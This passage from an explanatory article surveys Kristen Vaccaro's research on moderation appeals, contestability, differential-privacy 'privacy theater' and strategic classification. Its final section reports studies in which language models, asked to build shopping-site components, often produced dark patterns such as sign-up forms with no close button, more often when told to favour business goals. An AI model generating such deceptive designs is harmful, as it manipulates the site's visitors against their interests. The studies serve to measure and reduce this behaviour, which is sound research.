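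The designs also raised the value of user control, which had hardly featured on the report cards. Participants wanted to choose what they saw and who saw their posts, so that adult artwork, for example, could remain available to people who had agreed to see it. The researchers again suspect that their method influenced the result, since they had just asked participants to think about how users could influence moderation.

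The workshops are a good source of ideas but cannot show how widely users share them. The participants were few and self-selected, and 70% were women. The researchers recruited them because their communities had experienced harm, but about a third had neither experienced moderation nor heard about a friend's experience of it. No one in the LGBTQ+ groups identified as non-binary on the survey. The team told participants to assume that the platform supported their final design, and nobody built the designs, so the study could not test whether a jury would make better decisions than Facebook's moderators.

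### Who has to read the appeals?

Almost everything the participants wanted would take more human work. The 2021 paper acknowledges this objection, noting that moderators already suffer fatigue and trauma from what they see and that a jury system would expose ordinary users to the same material. Members of small communities would have to serve more often than others and might end up representing people who don't share their views.

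The burden is especially clear on Reddit, where unpaid volunteers moderate most communities and must let people appeal permanent bans. Atreja and colleagues note that moderators permanently banned over 4.9 million users from communities in 2021. If only 5% appealed, volunteers would have about 250,000 appeals to read, some of them abusive.

Atreja and his co-authors worked with Reddit moderators to build AppealMod, which makes appealing slightly harder. A banned user has to fill in a form about their past behaviour and their understanding of the community's rules before a moderator sees the appeal. Anyone who completes the form can then talk to a human moderator, who makes the final decision. The form follows a recommendation from Vaccaro's 2020 study that platforms "scaffold" appeals by showing users what reviewers will consider.

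The researchers tested AppealMod for four months in r/pics, a community of more than 29 million users. They randomly assigned people who appealed to either AppealMod or Reddit's usual process. About 70% of those assigned to AppealMod gave up before moderators saw their appeals, but moderators granted roughly as many appeals in that group as in the other. People also abandoned 91.3% of the appeals that contained toxic language, so moderators never had to read them.

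This is strong evidence, though not proof, that friction can save moderators work. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have contained similar shares of people with a good case, so the similar number of successful appeals suggests that most of those who gave up would have lost anyway. But the form also gave moderators more information, which could have led them to grant more of the appeals they saw and so hidden the fact that some deserving users gave up. A granted appeal also shows only that a moderator changed their mind, not that the original ban was wrong.

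AppealMod is also a poor fit for people who did nothing wrong. It asks banned users to reflect on their behaviour, which makes sense if they insulted someone, but Brown Eyes had only used his own name. Because the system handles one ban at a time, it also does not change the community's rules.

More recent work also examines what a meaningful challenge requires. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) covers algorithmic decisions in general. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's parent company, Meta, considered the question in a case about a disabled account. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, the board called on social media companies to let users give written reasons for an appeal and to tell them whether and how AI played a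 part. Vaccaro's experiment suggests that letting users write reasons may not make the process feel fairer, but those reasons could still give a reviewer the facts needed to correct a mistake.

### The dissertation

Vaccaro's doctoral dissertation, dated 2 December 2020, the year she moved to San Diego, combined her work on settings, appeals and contestability. Karahalios chaired the committee, which also included Hamilton, Sandvig, Sanmi Koyejo and Hari Sundaram. Vaccaro argued that the existing mechanisms "fall short of users' needs" because settings pleased people whether or not they worked, and appeals did not make moderation seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy. She therefore turned to contestability, and concluded from the workshops that users would need substantial support that platforms did not yet provide.

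The 2025 re-test weakens Vaccaro's finding about settings but supports her wider argument, since even the working slider hardly raised satisfaction. Her argument about appeals covers only how people perceive them, not how often appeals correct mistakes. She wrote that her dissertation "identifies few easy solutions", and she did not present contestability as a complete solution.

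## Faculty work at UC San Diego, 2020 to 2026

Vaccaro became an assistant professor in UC San Diego's Department of Computer Science and Engineering in 2020, after an entirely online visit. In her 2021 interview with the university, she said she wanted to design machine learning systems that give users more agency and control. She hoped to help people understand their privacy choices, and asked how platforms could moderate content "so that people have a say in how their community is governed". She favoured "seamful" design, which lets people see a system's faults, for the same purpose. At UC San Diego, she and her co-authors also studied these questions outside social media, in data collection, admissions decisions and AI-written web pages.

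Vaccaro's CV lists courses on human-centered AI and on "antisocial computing". In one autumn class, she let students choose a tenth of the topics. They wanted to discuss how depression and stress relate to social media. She said she would never have picked that topic, but that it led to a great discussion.

UC San Diego's faculty profile, *Kristen M. Vaccaro*, listed her as an assistant professor in January 2026 and as an associate professor by August 2026. The promotion could have come earlier, since universities don't always update such pages promptly. Both versions cite her 2018 placebo finding without mentioning the 2025 re-test that weakened it.

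Several of her other papers from these years are also about moderation, including a 2023 study of the challenges of moderating social virtual reality, led by Nazanin Sabri, and a 2025 paper on moderators who face harassment over their own identity while protecting their communities. *NewsGuesser* (2024) is about using curiosity to reduce selective exposure, the tendency to read news that fits one's existing views. Vaccaro has also worked on computing education, including the experiences of Chicano/Latino students in a large computer science programme and anonymity in online course forums. With 34 others, she co-wrote the report of the first Workshop on Generative AI and Law (2023), which does not set out her personal position.

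### A privacy promise that protects very little

Differential privacy adds random errors to data so that people can learn about a group without learning much about any one member. Mary Anne Smart, Vaccaro's doctoral student, led a study of how people respond when a company or researcher offers it. *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* (Smart, Sood and Vaccaro, 2022) illustrates the method with a survey of students about illegal drugs. Each student secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the student tosses again and writes "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

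A student who has used drugs will write "yes" 75% of the time, and one who hasn't will write it 25% of the time. No single answer proves anything, but the researcher can still estimate how common drug use is:

share who have used drugs ≈ 2 × (share answering "yes" − ¼)

If 30% of students answer "yes", about 10% have used drugs.

Now suppose the students roll a die instead, and answer truthfully unless they roll a 1, in which case a coin toss decides the answer. The estimate becomes more accurate, but each student has less protection. If 10% of students have used drugs, a "yes" has a 25% chance of being true under the coin method and a 55% chance under the die method.

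The parameter ε (epsilon) measures this difference. It limits how much more likely any answer can be for one person than for another:

ln [P(answer | one person's truth) / P(answer | another person's truth)] ≤ ε

The coin method has an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, and the die method ln 11, or about 2.4. A smaller ε means more privacy. A company can truthfully say that it uses differential privacy with any ε, even one so large that the errors hardly hide anything. Smart and her co-authors call this privacy theater, because people feel protected but aren't. Apple did not publish its ε at first, and researchers who reverse-engineered its software found much weaker protection than academics usually consider reasonable. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, worked with Kohli and Mulligan, who had also written about contestability, to propose a public register of companies' choices.

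Smart and colleagues tested whether vague explanations would persuade people to share data that had little protection. In April 2021 they asked 308 American adults to share a year of browsing history, as a table showing which of 200 websites they had visited. Software would supposedly flip each entry with a probability of 49%, 25% or 1% before the researchers saw it. These settings correspond to an ε of 9, 220 and 920 for the whole table. The values are large because ε adds up across all 200 entries. At 25%, each entry alone has the same protection as an answer under the coin method. At 1%, only about two entries would change, so the researchers would receive a nearly perfect record.

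People were also randomly assigned an explanation to read. One, from Uber, promised "strong and robust privacy assurances" without mentioning ε. Another, adapted from Apple, gave the value of ε but didn't explain what it meant. The researchers' own version told people roughly how many of their 200 answers would change. Anyone who agreed to share saw an upload progress bar, but the researchers collected nothing and revealed the deception afterwards.

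Neither the explanation nor the strength of the protection had a statistically significant effect on sharing. Sixty-four percent of participants had been willing to share before they heard about any protection, and 76% gave the same answer before and after the explanation. Across this survey and an earlier one, 82 people explained that they had nothing to hide and 66 that they wanted to help the researchers, while 40 found the privacy protection reassuring. In the earlier survey, some people also feared losing their payment if they refused, and one wrote, "I need money badly so it's worth the weird risk."

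This is not good evidence that vague promises are harmless. Each combination of explanation and setting had only about 34 people, and many trusted the researchers in a way they might not trust a company. The first request was also hypothetical while the second seemed real, so some people who changed their minds may have been reacting to the upload, which one participant called "a little daunting", rather than to the explanation. Among those who read the clear explanation of the weakest protection, all nine who had initially refused to share refused again. This suggested that clear explanations discourage people from sharing poorly protected data, but a larger replication did not support that idea.

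The protection was hard to explain in any case. In the earlier survey, which had 365 participants, people given the best of four explanations averaged 35% on the comprehension questions, though most participants felt they had understood well. In both surveys, 59% knew that someone who stole the data couldn't be certain which sites a person had visited. Only 29% in one survey and 39% in the other knew that the researchers couldn't be certain either, perhaps because people are used to protecting data from hackers but not from the people they give it to.

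Smart and her co-authors concluded that individuals should not have to judge whether a company's protection is adequate, and suggested expert audits as one alternative. Smart continued the work without Vaccaro in *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023), which tested odds-based and example-based explanations of ε with 963 people. Vaccaro chaired the committee for Smart's dissertation, *Understanding and Improving Privacy Communication* (2024).

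### Responding to an algorithm whose rules are known

Raman Ebrahimi, an engineering researcher at UC San Diego, led a study of how people respond to an algorithm when they know how it works. The Facebook users who liked a post and then hid it had been guessing how the feed worked. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) combines a mathematical model with an experiment, and was presented at the FAccT conference in 2025.

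Strategic classification is the study of algorithms that judge people who can change their behaviour in response. In the model, a company gives each feature of an applicant, such as a grade, a score *x* and a weight *θ*. The weights add up to 1, and the company accepts everyone who reaches a threshold:

θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ ≥ θ₀

Earlier models assumed that applicants would find the cheapest way to reach the threshold. Ebrahimi and his co-authors assumed that applicants misjudge the weights, even when they know them. One way to describe such mistakes is a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec for how people distort probabilities:

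p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ)

When γ is 1, there is no distortion, and lower values mean more distortion. With a γ of 0.5, a feature with 80% of the weight seems to have about 62%.

Suppose a college gives 80% of the weight to a test and 20% to an essay, and requires a total of 60. An applicant with 40 on the test and 60 on the essay has a total of 44, but with that distortion would see it as about 48. The applicant would put too much work into the essay, stop at a true total of about 57, and be surprised by the rejection. Other applicants would do more than they needed to, or give up when they could have succeeded.

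A company might seem certain to benefit from these mistakes, since they make people worse at gaming its system. But they can also keep out people it wants. Let Q be the number of qualified applicants who miss the threshold only because they misjudged the weights, and U the number of unqualified ones. If accepting a qualified person is worth u⁺ and accepting an unqualified one costs u⁻, then a company that ignores the bias is worse off because of it when

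u⁺ · Q > u⁻ · U

The October 2024 version of the paper prints this inequality backwards in its formal result but explains it correctly in words. The researchers also found that a company can do worse with biased applicants even when it knows about the bias and adjusts its rule. In one of their simulations, qualified applicants ended up better off than if everyone had been rational.

For the experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues recruited 100 Americans online in September 2024. Participants advised a family member on how to spend ten hours preparing a college application that an AI system would assess. A bar chart showed the true weight of each feature. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised its score by five points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each hour after that by one. The researchers randomly varied the number of features and whether their weights were similar.

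| What participants saw | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four features, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

With four unequal features, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the interview and none on the LinkedIn profile. On average, people spent about four hours too few on the interview, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the profile. The table makes performance look worse than it was, because it counts a slightly wrong plan the same as a terrible one.

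These results fit the idea that people underestimate the most important feature, but they don't establish it. Misjudged weights alone could explain the results only if γ were no higher than 0.64 with two unequal features and 0.55 with four. The researchers acknowledge that people may instead have read the chart correctly but been reluctant to neglect anything. When the weights were similar, participants who erred put too many hours into the résumé, which had started with a low score. The Prelec formula does not predict that. The samples were also small, with about 25 people in each version.

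Whatever the cause, an accurate explanation was not enough for most people facing unequal weights. This weakens transparency as a remedy, because applicants who respond badly to a published rule may lose out to others who are no better qualified but better at arithmetic. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proposes a framework for training classifiers to account for such biased responses.

### Dark patterns in shopping pages written by AI

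When people build a website with a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, the model's output may determine what choices visitors get. *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether those designs use dark patterns, which trick or pressure visitors. Ziwei Chen of the University of Michigan led the study, and Vaccaro was the last of four authors. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and CodeLlama-34b-Instruct.

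The researchers asked each model to write 13 common parts of a shopping site, such as a search bar or a newsletter sign-up. In some instructions they told it to keep the company's interests in mind, in others they emphasized the user's, and in the rest they mentioned neither. Two attempts at each combination produced 312 components. Three designers looked at images of them and decided by majority vote which contained a dark pattern.

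They found at least one dark pattern in 115 components, or 37%. The rate was 28% for CodeLlama and between 38% and 41% for the other models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate varied much more with the component's purpose. Newsletter sign-ups had dark patterns 92% of the time and discount offers 88%, while search bars and order tracking had few or none. The rate was 40% when instructions emphasized the company's interests and 34% when they emphasized the user's, a difference that could also have been due to chance.

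The 37% depends on a broad definition of a dark pattern. In 41 cases the designers objected to a pop-up or sign-up form with no button to close it, which in a static mock-up might be an oversight rather than a trick. They also counted a 10% discount for joining a mailing list, because it treats some customers better than others. The instructions may also have raised the number, since they required the models to make each component closely resemble one on a real shopping site, and those sites often use dark patterns.

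A larger version of the study, *Deception at Scale* (2026), covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3. This time Chen and colleagues found deceptive designs in 603 of 1,080 components, or 56%. The result does not mean that models had become more manipulative, because the researchers used a different classification and also asked the models to explain their designs, which exposed problems that were not visible on the page. For example, a bright button might look harmless until the model described it as a way to steer people toward a purchase.

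With more data, the effect of the instructions became clearer. The rate was 52.5% when the instructions mentioned nobody's interests and 68.3% when they emphasized business goals such as larger orders. A shop owner could easily emphasize such goals without intending to deceive anyone. The rate fell to 46.7% when the instructions emphasized the user's interests, but this drop was not statistically significant.

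The team then tried three other instructions on Gemini and DeepSeek, using six types of component. At baseline, 54.2% of the components were deceptive. The share was 48.6% when the team told the models to avoid deceptive designs, 45.8% when it listed six kinds of deception to avoid, and 38.9% when it listed twelve human values, including privacy and informed consent. The team describes the instructions as successful in the paper's conclusion, but the differences were not statistically significant. The improvement from the list of values came entirely from Gemini, which went from 22 deceptive components out of 36 to 11. DeepSeek produced 17 both times.

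The models in both studies are now old, so current rates could be quite different. Chen and her co-authors recommend that AI companies build human values into their models' standing instructions and warn users who ask for components that often turn out deceptive. The case for warnings is stronger because the risk varied greatly by component in both studies. Warning users who request sales banners or membership forms would not interrupt those who only want a search bar.
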